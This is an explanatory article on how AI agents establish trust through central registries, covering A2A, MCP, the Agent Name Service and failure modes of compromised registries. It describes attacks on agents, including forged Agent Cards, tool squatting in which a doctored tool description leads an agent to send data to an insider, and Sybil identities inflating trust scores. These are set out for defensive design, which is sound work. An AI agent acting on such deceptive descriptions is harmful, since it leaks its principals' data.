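# Central registries as the root of trust in AI agent security

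## What is a root of trust, and why do AI agents need one?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that acts for a person or an organisation and deals with other programs. Agents make purchases, query databases and hand work to one another, often across company lines and without a person watching each step, so they need a way to tell who they are dealing with. Many proposals combine cryptography with a registry, a service that records agents and answers queries about their names, keys, addresses, permissions or status. The cryptography is usually sound, but every other part of the system relies on the registry without verifying it. Security engineers call such a part a root of trust.

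Suppose Alice runs a small office and has given her purchasing agent a budget. The agent finds a shop selling the forty chairs she wants for €3,200, and it must now pay the shop's agent, which it has never dealt with. The two agents communicate over a network with no built-in security. As Smith (2019) points out in *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI) Design*, anyone can forge the source address on an internet packet. A message giving an account number for the payment could come from the shop or from Mallory, cryptographers' customary name for an attacker. A human buyer might notice an odd spelling in the web address, or phone the shop. Alice's agent can use only what arrives over the network and what somebody installed in it beforehand.

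### What a signature proves

In public-key cryptography, the shop generates a pair of numbers: a private key *sk*, which it keeps secret, and a public key *pk*, which anyone may see. Working out *sk* from *pk* is computationally infeasible. The shop signs a message *m* by computing a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone who has *pk* can run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which returns "valid" only if *s* came from the matching private key and *m* has not changed since. If Mallory alters one digit of the account number in transit, the check fails.

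A valid signature shows Alice's agent that somebody holding *sk* signed exactly this message, but not who that is. Mallory can generate a new key pair in well under a second, sign a message that begins "this is the chair shop", and attach the new public key. Verify will correctly return "valid", because Mallory does hold the matching private key.

Alice's agent lacks a key binding, the statement that a given public key belongs to a given named party. Smith likewise separates the signature, which ties a message to the holder of a private key, from the mapping that ties the public key to an identifier, and says the security of the whole arrangement is "contingent on the mapping's security". KERI, Smith's own design, derives the identifier from the key so that nobody has to supply that mapping, but Alice's agent would still have to find out which identifier belongs to the chair shop.

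### Certificates, and where the chain stops

Alice could visit the shop, copy down its public key and type it into her agent's settings. This works well, but only for suppliers she already knows, so the usual solution is a third party. A certificate authority is an organisation that checks who controls a name and then signs a key binding, such as "shop.example has public key *pk*". The signed statement is a certificate. Alice's agent can check it with the authority's public key, but the agent first needs to know that this key really is the authority's, which is the same problem it had with the shop's key.

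A second authority can certify the first, a third can certify the second, and so on. *Certification Path Building* (Cooper, 2005) describes how software follows such a chain until every binding traces back to a single key that the software already accepts. In Alice's case, the chain might have three keys. Her agent's software ships with the public key of a root authority. The root authority has signed a certificate for an intermediate authority, which has signed one for shop.example. The agent checks the intermediate's certificate with the root key, the shop's certificate with the intermediate's key, and the payment message with the shop's key.

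At each of those steps, Alice's agent can use arithmetic to check a signature, such as the intermediate authority's signature on the shop's certificate. But it can't check whether the intermediate authority looked properly into who controls shop.example, or whether its staff were honest. The agent has to rely on the care and honesty of both authorities without being able to verify either.

A signature cannot establish trust in the key at the top of the chain. Root authorities often distribute their keys in self-signed certificates, which prove that the holder of the key signed a statement about itself, but an attacker can do that too. A root key instead serves as a trust anchor. NIST's *trust anchor*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, defines this as a key that a verifier trusts because someone built it into hardware or software, or installed it securely through a separate channel,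 "rather than because it is vouched for by another trusted entity".

"Root of trust" is a wider term than "trust anchor". Smith defines it as a "component or process of the system upon which other components or processes are reliant". NIST's *roots of trust* entry includes a shorter definition, a starting point that is implicitly trusted. An international standard, quoted in the *root of trust* entry of the Estonian glossary AKIT, adds that such a component must always behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected". Together, these definitions describe a component whose correctness everything else in the system relies on and that nothing inside the system checks. If Alice's agent takes its key bindings from a registry, the registry is the root of trust, and the registry's public key, stored in the agent's settings, is the trust anchor.

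NIST's fuller definition describes what a root of trust ought to be, a highly reliable component that must be secure by design. Smith deliberately extends the term to anything that people in fact rely on, trustworthy or not, and that reading seems more useful for agent registries. A web service with a database behind it becomes a root of trust as soon as other programs accept its answers without checking them, however well or badly its owners run it.

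Smith also separates primary roots from secondary ones. A primary root is the only source of some trust that the system needs, while a secondary root fills a role that another component could fill instead. A registry that is the only source of key bindings is a primary root. If Alice's agent could get the same binding from two independent services, each would be a secondary root. An agent that deals with strangers must have some root, because every chain of checks has to stop somewhere, but its designers can choose which component serves as the root and how much depends on it.

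### What the web, A2A and MCP already provide

The web splits the problem between the domain name system (DNS), which gives out names such as shop.example and translates them into network addresses, and certificate authorities, which bind those names to public keys. A browser ships with a list of root authorities' keys, and when it opens a secure connection, the site presents a certificate that chains up to one of them. The certificate establishes that the browser has reached whoever controls shop.example, but not that shop.example is an honest business or the shop Alice had in mind. Smith stresses how much of this depends on administrators: the holder of a domain name rents it and keeps it only as long as the administrator permits, and an attacker who hijacks DNS records or internet routes can get an authority to issue a false certificate that passes verification. Smith also distinguishes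 where a system runs from who controls it: DNS runs on machines all over the world, but its control is central because one organisation administers it.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets one agent delegate work to another without seeing its inner workings. Google released it in April 2025. According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), its first full version was frozen in March 2026 and the project joined the Agentic AI Foundation that August. The shop would publish an Agent Card, a small file at a fixed path on its domain that describes what its agent does, where to reach it and how to authenticate. Alice's agent could fetch the card from that path, find it through a catalogue, or have it preconfigured. The A2A specification recommends confirming the server's identity by checking its certificate against trusted certificate authorities, the same method the web uses. The shop's agent must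 in turn authenticate every request, but Alice's agent has to obtain its credentials outside the protocol. Each implementation decides what an authenticated agent may do. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) notes that even when an agent stops mid-task to ask for authorisation, the meaning of the answer is defined outside A2A. The protocol also has no standard registry, and the second part of Ghumare's guide adds that a separate protocol handles payment settlement.

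The shop may also sign its card, but Alice's agent must again establish whose key made the signature. AG2's *Card Signing*, documentation for an agent-building framework, explains that a client fetches the card before it has any reason to trust the other side, and anyone who can substitute a card can redirect the client's calls. Ghumare describes one such attack, known as shadowing, in which the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address. A signature exposes the edit if Alice's agent has the shop's real key. But the A2A rules let the agent take that key either from its own trusted store or from a web address given in the signature block. If Mallory wrote the whole card, including that web address, the card will verify against Mallory's key. An agent that follows the address without checking whose it is has confirmed only that the card is intact. Ghumare advises verifying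 the signature and then deciding separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key with the work.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers the relationship between an agent and the tools or data it uses. Alice's agent might use it to read her budget or to search the shop's stock. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), makes authorisation optional and bases it on OAuth, the web standard by which a service grants a program limited access through a token. When the agent calls a protected tool without a token, the tool's server refuses and points to a file naming its authorisation server. The agent contacts the authorisation server, the user approves, and the agent receives a token valid only for that tool server. The specification does not cover how the authorisation server works. To catch a reply from the wrong authorisation server, the agent compares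 the issuer named in the reply with one it recorded earlier. According to the specification, this check "provides no protection if the expected issuer was obtained from an unvalidated source". Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, interprets the latest revision as established OAuth practice spelled out for agents, with no fundamentally new concepts.

So both protocols use the web's root of trust instead of defining their own. The people deploying them can add another authority, and they commonly choose a registry.

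### Five jobs under one name

The word "registry" covers at least five functions, and on the web different organisations perform them. Treating them as one function causes much of the confusion about what damage a registry can do.

| Job | What it settles for Alice's agent | Who does it on the web |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | Which address goes with shop.example | The domain name system |
| Key binding | Which public key belongs to that name | Certificate authorities |
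| Admission | Who may hold a name or appear in a listing | Domain registries and registrars |
| Permission | What an agent may do, such as charge Alice up to €3,200 | Each site, for its own resources |
| Revocation | Whether a key, credential or listing still counts | Mainly the authority that issued it |

An agent registry may do one of these jobs or all five. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* describes a service, still in preview, as the official centralised repository of information about public MCP servers. The service handles naming and admission by giving a publisher a name such as com.example/server only after the publisher proves control of the matching domain or GitHub account. The key binding is kept outside the registry. Under the Model Context Protocol authentication guide, a domain owner places a public key in a DNS record or in a file on the domain's website, then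 logs in by signing with the private key. The registry does not handle permission, and it relies on package registries and downstream marketplaces to scan code for malware.

Revocation is the weakest part. The registry's maintainers can remove a malicious entry by hand, but end users' applications are supposed to read from downstream marketplaces, which might fetch updates only once an hour, so a removed entry can remain there for a while. A publisher whose key has leaked must delete the old DNS record itself, because the registry tries every valid key it finds published. This also means Mallory could publish under the shop's name by taking over the shop's DNS account, without attacking the registry.

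A service that supplies both an agent's address and its key carries a different risk from one that supplies only the address. Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*, compare five agent registries and want each to show how to verify an agent's identity, detect tampering with its advertised abilities, and withdraw access once trust breaks down. Suppose Alice's agent gets the shop's address from one service and its key from somewhere else. A false address then sends the agent to the wrong machine, but the impostor there cannot produce the shop's signature. If the same service supplies both, it can give the agent the impostor's address and the impostor's key, and the signature check will pass.

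### Three ways to fail

A registry can fail in three ways. The mildest is a crash, when the registry stops responding and Alice's agent either waits or uses a stored copy of its records, which may include a key that the shop cancelled that morning.

In the second kind of failure, the registry follows the rules and answers every query correctly, but its operator studies the queries. Cryptographers call such an operator "honest but curious". If Alice's agent looks up a chair shop, then a removal firm, then a commercial landlord, the operator can guess that she is moving offices before her staff know. Singh and colleagues say a registry should protect its users against this, and they single out clinical research and collaborations between institutions, where the pattern of lookups alone can reveal who is working with whom.

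In the third case the registry gives false answers. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, in which a component may behave in any way instead of just stopping. The operator may be dishonest or under outside pressure, or an intruder may have stolen the registry's signing key. Alice's agent cannot tell which has happened, because each time it receives a properly signed statement that Mallory's key belongs to the shop. The hardest version to catch is equivocation, in which different askers get different answers. The shop looks up its own entry and finds the right key. A few seconds later Alice's agent looks up the same entry, receives Mallory's key, and pays.

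## Why do so many agent-security designs rely on a central registry?

Several published designs would make Alice's agent depend on one registry for most of what it knows about the chair shop. They use a single registry because its operator can turn impostors away, quickly expel an agent that misbehaves, and look up who owns it. The designs differ in how many of the five jobs they centralise and in what they assume about the people who run the registry.

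### The Agent Name Service, step by step

*Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala et al., 2025) proposes a public directory of agents modelled on DNS. An agent could search it by name or capability and check the identity of any agent it found. Each name gives an agent's identifier, capability, provider and version, followed by an optional label, as in the paper's example, textProcessor.DocumentTranslation.AcmeCorp.v2.1.hipaa. A prefix shows which protocol the agent uses.

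A registration authority vets applicants, a certificate authority signs their certificates, and a registry database stores the results. The chair shop would register its sales agent like this:

1. The shop generates a key pair. It sends the registration authority a description of the agent and a certificate signing request, which is a message asking for a certificate for the shop's public key.
2. The registration authority checks who the shop is and whether the application meets the registry's policies. It may do this automatically or have a person look.
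3. If the application passes, the registration authority forwards the signing request to the certificate authority, which issues the certificate.
4. The registration authority stores the certificate and the agent's details in the registry, then sends the shop a confirmation.

The shop has to renew before its registration or certificate expires, and the registration authority then checks it again.

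Alice's agent later looks up the shop by sending the name and the range of versions it can work with. The service splits the name into its parts and searches the registry for agents with the same protocol, identifier, capability and provider. If it finds several versions, it picks the newest compatible one. It then fetches that agent's endpoint record, which contains data (including the address), a signature *s* and a certificate.

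The record must pass two checks. The first is Verify(*pk*<sub>R</sub>, data, *s*), where *pk*<sub>R</sub> is the registry's public key. The second follows the certificate upwards:

1. Find the authority that signed the certificate.
2. If the certificate has been revoked, reject it.
3. If the signing authority is the one the system calls TrustedCA, accept it.
4. Otherwise, repeat the process with the signing authority's own certificate, and reject the record if the chain runs out before reaching TrustedCA.

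Both checks depend on the registry. It holds the private key that matches *pk*<sub>R</sub>, and it runs TrustedCA, the certificate authority that Huang and colleagues name as the trust anchor. If Mallory controls both the private key and TrustedCA, Mallory can issue a certificate that binds the shop's name to a new key, sign a record containing a false address, and pass every check.

Mallory might not need to corrupt both the registry and the certificate authority. Suppose Mallory has stolen only the registry's signing key, but holds a genuine certificate from honestly registering an agent under another name. Mallory could attach that certificate to a false record for the chair shop. The published algorithm checks that the certificate chains up to TrustedCA, but it never compares the name on the certificate with the name that Alice's agent asked for. The paper describes certificates as binding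 keys to agent names, so a careful programmer would probably add the comparison. Mallory would then have to corrupt the certificate authority as well.

It also matters who runs the checks. In the paper's flow diagram, the name service verifies the record and then returns the address, but in the security section, clients verify the registry's signature themselves. An agent that leaves verification to the service is relying on the registry to check its own records.

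Huang and colleagues consider attackers who try to put false data into the registry. The registry's operator runs all of their proposed defences, which are strict vetting by the registration authority, signed responses, and access controls on the database. If the registry's key is stolen, they say the operator should revoke its certificate immediately. Their design allows the database to be spread over many machines, but this would protect mainly against crashes, because every copy would still depend on one certificate authority. A 2026 specification of the Agent Name Service adds a public log, which is discussed in a later section.

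### Registries with an administrator

In *Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting*, Narajala, Huang and Habler (2025) designed a registry for use inside a company to prevent tool squatting, which means registering or describing a tool deceptively so that agents will trust it. In one example, an insider edits the description of a tool that adds up sales figures, adding a claim that the tool also copies its data to a backup service, which the insider controls. An agent reads this, takes the backup for an official feature, and sends the figures to the insider's service. The insider does not need to change the tool's code. The agent is fooled because it gets the description directly from the tool's server and has no approved version to compare it with.

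The registry would supply the approved version. An administrator registers every agent and tool. When an agent wants to use a tool, it presents a token carrying its registered identifier, and the system looks up the agent and confirms that the tool is on its permitted list. The system then applies the company's policies, such as a rule that analysts may call a text summariser up to 1,000 times a day. It also checks the tool's trust score, a number based on factors such as known vulnerabilities in the software the tool depends on. If these checks pass, the agent receives a short-lived credential for that tool alone.

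This puts all five jobs in one place, so Narajala and colleagues say they "are assuming we always have a trusted administrator." In another of their examples, a rogue administrator registers a malicious code scanner as SecureCodeAnalyzerV2 and changes the policy so that every code-scanning agent may use it. The scanner then plants backdoors in the company's software. The registry would not stop this, because the registration is valid under its own rules. Narajala and colleagues suggest having a second person review each registration, which would help, but the same people would also have to protect the policy settings. They leave simulated attacks on the design to future work, so the case for it rests on reasoning about how it should behave.

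The MCP Registry centralises much less, because it mainly handles naming and admission. But it does check that a publisher controls the domain behind a name. A marketplace that simply copies the listing trusts the registry's maintainers to have run that check properly and not changed the entry afterwards.

Many companies already manage their staff's accounts in Entra, Microsoft's cloud directory, and Microsoft Entra Agent ID extends this arrangement to agents. A company's administrators can give an agent an identity, grant it access and disable it, much as they would with an employee's account. The administrators decide which agents to admit, while Microsoft runs the directory and issues the tokens. A company whose staff already log in through Entra has to trust hardly anyone new when it registers its agents there. This is a good reason for a single company to centralise, but it doesn't apply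 to Alice's agent and the shop's, which belong to different companies.

### Do four other proposals share the dependence?

In *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026), Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru regard reliance on a central registry as widespread. They study SAGA, an architecture in which a central "Provider" registers agents and enforces rules about who may contact whom. They say four other proposals have a similar weakness, since three "rely on a centrally trusted registry as a root of trust" and the fourth relies on a trusted Agent Name Service. This description is accurate for one of the four, partly accurate for two, and inaccurate for the remaining one, at least in its July 2025 version.

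*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Secure MCP, an extension of MCP with a Trusted Component Registry that covers users, agents, tool servers, models and datasets. Only registered components may take part, and each gets a 32-character identity code. A developer who registers an agent submits fingerprints of its code or model and a description of what it should and should not do. The registration service verifies these, and a credential service then issues a certificate or a verifiable credential, which is a signed statement that the agent can show to others. Two components use these credentials to authenticate each other when they open a session. The verifier also uses registry records to confirm that each agent in a chain of delegation had the authority to pass the task on.

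Hou and colleagues list 26 security risks and match each with a part of their design. The registry is part of the match for nine, including lookalike names, duplicate tool names and "rug pulls", in which a harmless tool turns malicious in an update. The list does not include a false or compromised registry. They do describe the credential services as independent, so in principle one organisation could vet agents while another signed their keys. An attacker would then have to corrupt both to obtain a false credential through the normal procedure.

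*Fortifying the Agentic Web* (Huang, Mehmood and colleagues, 2025) combines the Agent Name Service with decentralised identifiers, which resolve to a document containing an agent's keys. The paper presents these identifiers as verifiable without a central authority. But the name service still has a registration authority that vets agents and a certificate authority that signs their keys, so Laws and colleagues are right about the trusted name service. The design calls for a network of linked registries instead of a single one, and Huang and colleagues criticise SAGA for being centralised. This limits how much each operator controls, but Alice's agent would still have to trust whichever registry had vouched for the shop.

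The paper describes its approach as "zero trust", a security principle usually summed up as "never trust, always verify". The system applies this principle to agents by continually checking their credentials and behaviour. The paper's attacker model is narrower than the principle implies. The attacker can plant malicious instructions in agents' memories and coordinate attacks across several agents, but cannot forge a signature without the private key. The paper does not list running a registry or a certificate authority among the attacker's powers.

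*Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging Google's A2A Protocol* (Habler, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which is mostly a guide to defending A2A systems, depends even less on a registry. It suggests five defences against forged Agent Cards: a trusted registry, cards signed through a certificate authority, secure connections with certificate checks, reputation scores, and cleaning a card's text before a language model reads it. Since the card sits on the agent's own website, a developer could follow most of this advice without an agent registry, but would then depend on the web's certificate authorities.

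*Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) is the poorest fit. The version dated 21 July 2025 recommends seven changes to how A2A handles payments and personal data: tokens that expire quickly, stronger checks on the customer, narrower permissions, explicit consent, direct transfer of sensitive data, one approval for a group of related payments, and compliance with payment rules. None of them is a registry of agents. Laws and colleagues cite the work under a different title, so they may have meant another version.

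Louck and colleagues give the example of a holiday booking with a $1,000 hotel, a $500 flight and a $50 taxi. The user approves the three payments, and the agent asks the user's bank for a token that lasts five minutes and covers only those payments. The booking agent presents the token, and the bank pays after confirming with the user by text message or biometric check. The bank has a great deal of power here, but it already held the money, so nobody has to trust a new institution to decide what an agent may spend.

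| Design | Jobs it centralises | Whom it assumes to be honest |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Name Service | Naming, key binding, admission, revocation | The registration and certificate authorities |
| Tool registry of Narajala and colleagues | All five | The administrator |
| MCP Registry | Naming, admission, removal of listings | The maintainers |
| Entra Agent ID | Key binding, admission, permission, revocation | Microsoft and the company's administrators |
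| Secure MCP of Hou and colleagues | Naming, admission, revocation, and key binding through credential services; a separate policy engine handles permission | The registry and the credential services |
| Zero-trust architecture | Naming, key binding and admission, divided among linked registries | Each registry, for the agents it lists, and the certificate authority |
| A2A guide by Habler and colleagues | None necessarily, as the registry is optional | The web's certificate authorities |
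| A2A proposal by Louck and colleagues | No registry; the bank decides on payments | The bank |

Designs that set out to give agents an identity depend on a central registry, while those that only harden an existing protocol depend on one less or not at all. The latter still rely on the web's certificate authorities, but these are many organisations with long experience, and every browser user already relies on them.

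### What an operator can do that separate agents cannot

The strongest practical argument for a central registry is probably revocation. Suppose the chair shop learns at 10:00 that someone has stolen its private key. Without a registry, the shop would have to warn everyone who has stored the matching public key, including customers it has never heard of. With the Agent Name Service, the shop reports the theft once and the certificate authority revokes the certificate. Huang and colleagues recommend that agents cache a record for no more than 300 seconds by default. If Alice's agent fetched the shop's record at 9:59, it could keep using that record until 10:04, and its next lookup would fail.

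The system that runs the tool registry also issues the credentials, so when an administrator deactivates an agent, its registration and current credentials stop working at the same time. Any credential that is missed soon expires. Revocation is only this fast if everyone checks the registry often, and the marketplaces that copy the MCP Registry may not.

A central operator can also apply one policy everywhere. A company with 40 agents and 200 tools has 8,000 possible pairings, and if each tool's owner sets the rules separately, some rules will be wrong or out of date. Hou and colleagues give the example of a rule that allows a sensitive operation only if the task's risk is below "medium" and a verified human appears somewhere in the chain of delegation. To apply this rule, a tool has to know who is in the chain behind the agent calling it, which is much easier to confirm when every party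 has a record in the same system.

This argument is convincing within a single company, where somebody already has the authority to set the rules. Usually nobody has that authority across companies. Alice decides what her agent may spend and the shop decides what discounts its agent may offer, and neither has any reason to let a registry make those decisions.

Accountability is another reason for strangers to want a registry. Habler and colleagues describe an attacker who publishes a forged card on a domain with a name close to a real one. Suppose Mallory does this to the chair shop. The connection is secure and the certificate is valid, because Mallory controls the misspelt domain. Alice's agent pays, but no chairs arrive. Alice has only a domain name and a public key, which may not be enough to identify a person.

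In the Agent Name Service, the registration authority would have checked which legal entity stood behind the agent. SAGA ties each agent to a person whose identity an outside service has confirmed. Laws and colleagues argue that this deters harm, because an agent can misbehave without consequences if nobody can trace its actions. It also lets the operator refuse the next agent from the same owner, which is hard if owners can return under a new key. But the benefit depends on how good the identity checks are. A registry that accepts any email address as proof of identity would give Alice little more than the domain name did.

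Cost and speed also favour a central design. Huang and colleagues compare five ways to build an agent registry. They rate the centralised version as having low latency, operating cost and complexity, and strong consistency, meaning that every reader sees the latest change. They rate a blockchain as equally consistent, but with high latency, cost and complexity. They rate a distributed hash table, which spreads the records over many peers, as the most scalable, but it may return outdated records. The centralised version does worst on fault tolerance, and they recommend it for smaller or private deployments. These ratings are judgements, as they had not yet benchmarked their own prototype.

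Latency may also matter less for agents than for web browsers. Laws and colleagues timed agents in Europe and Asia that used a central Provider in the United States. The Provider added about a third of a second to each task, while the language models took between 8 and 34 seconds. A registry could be several times slower before most users noticed. Operating cost and complexity are stronger reasons for using a central registry, especially for a small organisation that would otherwise have to run several servers and keep them in agreement.

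### Douceur's result on false identities

The best-known theoretical argument for a central authority is *The Sybil Attack* (2002), by John Douceur of Microsoft Research. In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities and passes them off as separate participants. Douceur asked whether a group of computers could prevent this on their own. In his model, participants have no earlier relationships and know one another only through the messages they exchange. Each must decide which of the identities it meets belong to different parties.

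One approach is to make every newcomer prove that it has some resource, for instance by solving a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer a minute. Let *ρ* be the attacker's computing power divided by that of the weakest participant the system has to admit. Douceur showed that the attacker can pass as *ρ* participants, rounded down to a whole number. If the weakest participant is an office laptop and Mallory rents machines with 200 times its power, Mallory can appear as 200 separate chair shops.

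That figure assumes that everyone takes the test at the same time. If newcomers can take it whenever they arrive, Mallory can solve one puzzle, register, and start on the next with the same machines, creating an unlimited number of identities. Simultaneous tests are hard to arrange in a large system that people join every day, and everyone would have to repeat the test whenever the group admitted somebody new.

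The other approach is to accept newcomers that existing participants vouch for. If each identity needs *q* vouchers, attackers who hold *q* accepted identities can vouch for as many more as they like. Even a single attacker with no more computing power than a laptop can create multiple identities if the honest participants run their tests at different times. The attacker can pass each test in turn, presenting one identity to the first *q* participants, another to the next *q*, and so on. With *n* honest participants, this yields ⌊*n*/*q*⌋ false identities, so 1,000 participants who each require five vouchers would let in 200.

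Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a logically central authority, except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the participants' resources are and how well they coordinate. A logically central authority makes decisions as a single entity, but it could still run on many machines.

This is a strong argument for agents, which cost almost nothing to copy. It matters most where numbers carry weight. Huang and colleagues, in the zero-trust architecture, give each agent a trust score

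*T* = *αB* + *βR* + *γH* + *δC*,

where *B* reflects recent behaviour, *R* the opinions of other agents, *H* past performance and *C* compliance with the rules, and the four weights add up to 1. Suppose each weight is 0.25 and each component runs from 0 to 1. If Mallory's 200 false agents praise one another until *R* rises from 0.2 to 1, each gains 0.2 on its overall score without having done anything useful. Some check on who may join is needed before the opinions of other agents can mean much.

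The model's assumptions limit this argument, however. Many agents will belong to companies that already have contracts, bank accounts and trading histories with each other, which provide evidence that Douceur's participants lack. A central authority also helps only if it limits how many identities each party can get. A registry that gives a free account to anyone who asks would admit Mallory's 200 shops without requiring them to solve any puzzles. Huang and colleagues recognise this and advise that registration should make false identities difficult or costly to create.

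The result also supports centralizing only one of the five jobs, deciding who may join. It doesn't show that the same authority should publish agents' addresses, vouch for their keys or decide what they may do. When Alice's agent pays a shop that she chose herself, it doesn't matter how many other identities Mallory has, as long as the agent has the right key for the shop. Designers seem to combine the jobs largely because it is convenient. Once the registration authority has checked the shop, it already has the shop's name, address and public key, so issuing the certificate takes little extra work.

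## What stops being guaranteed when the registry is dishonest or compromised?

Security proofs for agent protocols are conditional. They show that impostors will fail if certain premises hold, and one of those premises is usually that the registry is honest. For Alice's agent and the chair shop, there are three premises, where *pk* is the key that the registry gives out for shop.example:

1. If Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) returns "valid", somebody holding the matching private key signed the message *m*.
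2. The chair shop, and nobody else, holds that private key.
3. Alice's agent ran the check on a fresh message from the present session, and the result was "valid".

Together, these premises imply that Alice's agent is talking to the chair shop. Decades of cryptographic research support premise 1, and the agent can confirm premise 3 itself, but it has only the registry's record for premise 2. If that record is false, the proof still contains no error, because its guarantee applies only when premise 2 holds.

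Designers often state openly that they assume an honest, uncompromised registry. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a Global Agent Registry signs an identity card for every agent. The paper assumes that the registry's root key is safe, that the registry checks developers and operators accurately, that the software guarding each agent's private key works correctly, and that the cryptography is sound. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the Provider follows the protocol and that nobody tampers with its records. *SoulAuth* (2026), an identity system for people and long-lived agents, covers an attacker who attaches a key to somebody else's identity. But it classes the complete compromise of root keys, stored records and core software as a "foundational trust failure" and does not model it.

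Such assumptions are acceptable, but readers can easily forget them. *InterSAGE* rates the guarantee of agents' identities as "cryptographic" in a summary table, but that guarantee would end if someone stole the registry's root key. The paper puts such theft outside the protocol's scope, to be handled by measures such as special hardware for storing keys.

### One false binding

Suppose the registry's entry for shop.example contains Mallory's public key, *pk*<sub>M</sub>, and the address of Mallory's server. Alice's agent wants forty chairs and proceeds as follows:

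1. It looks up shop.example and receives the false record with the registry's signature. The signature is valid.
2. It follows the certificate for *pk*<sub>M</sub> up to the trust anchor. The chain is complete, and nobody has revoked any certificate in it.
3. It connects to the address and sends a random number that it has never used before. Mallory signs the number with the private key matching *pk*<sub>M</sub>. The signature is valid, so this is not a recording of an old session.
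4. It receives an invoice for €3,200 with an account number. The signature is valid, and the amount is within Alice's limit.
5. It pays.

The checks correctly established that the registry signed the record and that the other party holds the private key. The connection is also encrypted, so only Mallory can read what Alice's agent sends. The only false statement is that *pk*<sub>M</sub> belongs to the chair shop, and none of the steps tests that claim.

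Adding more checks of this kind would not help. If the shop loses a laptop and replaces its key, an honest registry publishes the new key, and Alice's agent meets a seller who can sign with it. If the shop has replaced nothing, a dishonest registry can invent the change on Mallory's behalf. Alice's agent again receives a new key, properly signed by the registry, and meets a seller who can sign with it. A check that uses only these messages must give the same result in both cases. Accepting the new key means Mallory gets paid in the second case, while refusing it means the shop can never recover from losing a key. AKIT quotes a definition in which nobody can detect a root of trust's misbehaviour, and this is what that means in practice. Detection needs information that did not come through the registry, such as an old copy of the shop's key, another customer's answer or a phone call.

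Extra evidence at registration makes no difference when the registry is dishonest or compromised. In *InterSAGE*, an identity card ties an agent to its developer, its code, the person who operates it and the setting in which it runs. An impostor is supposed to have to pass checks on all four, which the registry performs once, when it issues the card. When two agents meet later, each confirms that the registry signed the other's card and that the card has neither expired nor been revoked. A thief with the root key can therefore skip registration and sign a card with all four fields filled in.

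*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) includes a test of a corrupted registry entry. The experimenters registered a user under an unrelated public key, then submitted 1,000 messages that the user had signed with their real key. The verifier rejected all 1,000, which the paper reports as a false-acceptance rate of 0%. This shows that a false binding locks out the real owner. It doesn't show that impostors would be rejected, because someone holding the private key that matches the false entry would produce signatures that pass.

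A verifier can catch one unusual kind of false binding by itself. *PCM* (2026), a format for signed messages between agents, warns about certain malformed public keys for which a forged signature passes on any message. Many software libraries don't check for them. If the registry listed such a key for the chair shop, anyone could pose as the shop, but a program that checks for these keys would reject it. Mallory would use a normal key, which this check wouldn't catch.

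### Six failures

A false binding is only one way a registry can fail. *SecureClaw* (2026), a design for controlling what an agent can read and do, goes through the trusted components and states which guarantee fails if an attacker takes over each one. The table below does the same for the different ways a registry can fail.

| Failure | Property lost | Can the victim notice? | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
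| False binding: the shop's name leads to Mallory's key | Authentication, and secrecy of whatever the agent sends to the impostor | Alice can if her agent kept the shop's old key; the shop can if the registry shows it the same false entry | Stored keys, existing sessions, and records signed by an owner whose key Alice has from elsewhere |
| False admission: Mallory joins without a proper identity check | Accountability, and any limit on fake identities | Rarely, as Mallory's own key binding is true | Authentication of everyone else |
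| Withheld revocation: a cancelled key still counts as valid | The power to shut out a thief or a rogue agent | The owner can by looking up its own entry, unless the registry equivocates | Expiry dates, and warnings sent directly to known contacts |
| Equivocation: Alice and the shop get different answers | A common view of the facts | Only if they compare answers | Stored keys; two signed, contradictory answers for the same moment also prove the lie |
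| Omission: the shop is missing from search results | Availability, and a fair choice of seller | Hardly ever | Authentication, and contact with agents already known |
| Leaked metadata: the operator sells or loses the records of who looked up whom | Privacy | No | Authentication, and the contents of direct sessions |

Laws and colleagues worked out what a malicious Provider could do in SAGA, and two of their cases suggest that the table's third column is too optimistic. When an owner asks the Provider to revoke an agent, the Provider can discard the request and report success, so the owner has no reason to look further. The Provider can also confirm a new user's registration but store corrupted details or nothing.

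Omission is hard to notice for a different reason: it has many innocent explanations. *OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper* (Xu, 2026) describes an agent network with separate services for registration, publication and search, and lists nine possible causes of a missing search result, including a rejected application, a delay in publishing, an index that has fallen behind and a query that didn't match. Xu wants the services to publish enough about their status for users to tell these apart. But a dishonest operator could blame the index for a result it had deliberately left out, and most shops would probably believe the excuse.

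The failures also differ in how much an operator can repair afterwards. An honest replacement Provider can correct a false binding in seconds, though it can't recover the €3,200. If the old Provider skipped identity checks, Laws and colleagues say that every user might have to prove their identity again, because nobody knows which accounts are false. SAGA allows each person only one account, so a corrupted registration can keep someone out even after the Provider is honest again. An honest Provider also can't undo the theft of email addresses and login details, which endangers accounts elsewhere if people have reused their passwords.

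### Stolen key, altered database or dishonest operator?

These look the same to Alice, but they give an attacker different powers and need different repairs. *Adverse Actions by a Certification Authority (CA) or Repository Manager* (Kent and Ma, 2017) makes the distinction for the system that certifies who holds which blocks of internet addresses. An attacker who controls only the place where records are published can delete a record, hold back a new version, or damage one so that its signature fails. They normally need the holder's private key to replace a record with a false one that passes verification, revoke a certificate, or add a new signed record.

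An altered database therefore does limited harm if the intruder can't reach the keys that sign its records. Mallory could delete the chair shop's record or restore last year's version, but a changed address would fail verification. Many registries instead keep a signing key on the server and sign each answer as they send it. *PEP 458*, a proposal for signing packages on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, points out that an intruder in such a repository can edit the files and sign them with the keys stored there. The altered database is then as dangerous as a stolen key for as long as the intruder has access.

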